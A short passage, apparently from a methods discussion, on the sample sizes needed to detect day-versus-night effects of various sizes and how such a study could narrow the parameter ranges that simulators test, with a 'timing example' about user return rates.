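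A study that asked different people by day and at night would need about 230 people in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.33, and about 8,100 to detect one of 0.06. Asking the same people at both times could reduce these numbers. The result would narrow the range of values that simulators have to cover. For example, if the study put d between −0.05 and 0.10, testers could drop the runs at 0.33 and 0.62. In the timing example, waiting for night would then be worthwhile only if at least 87% of users came back.
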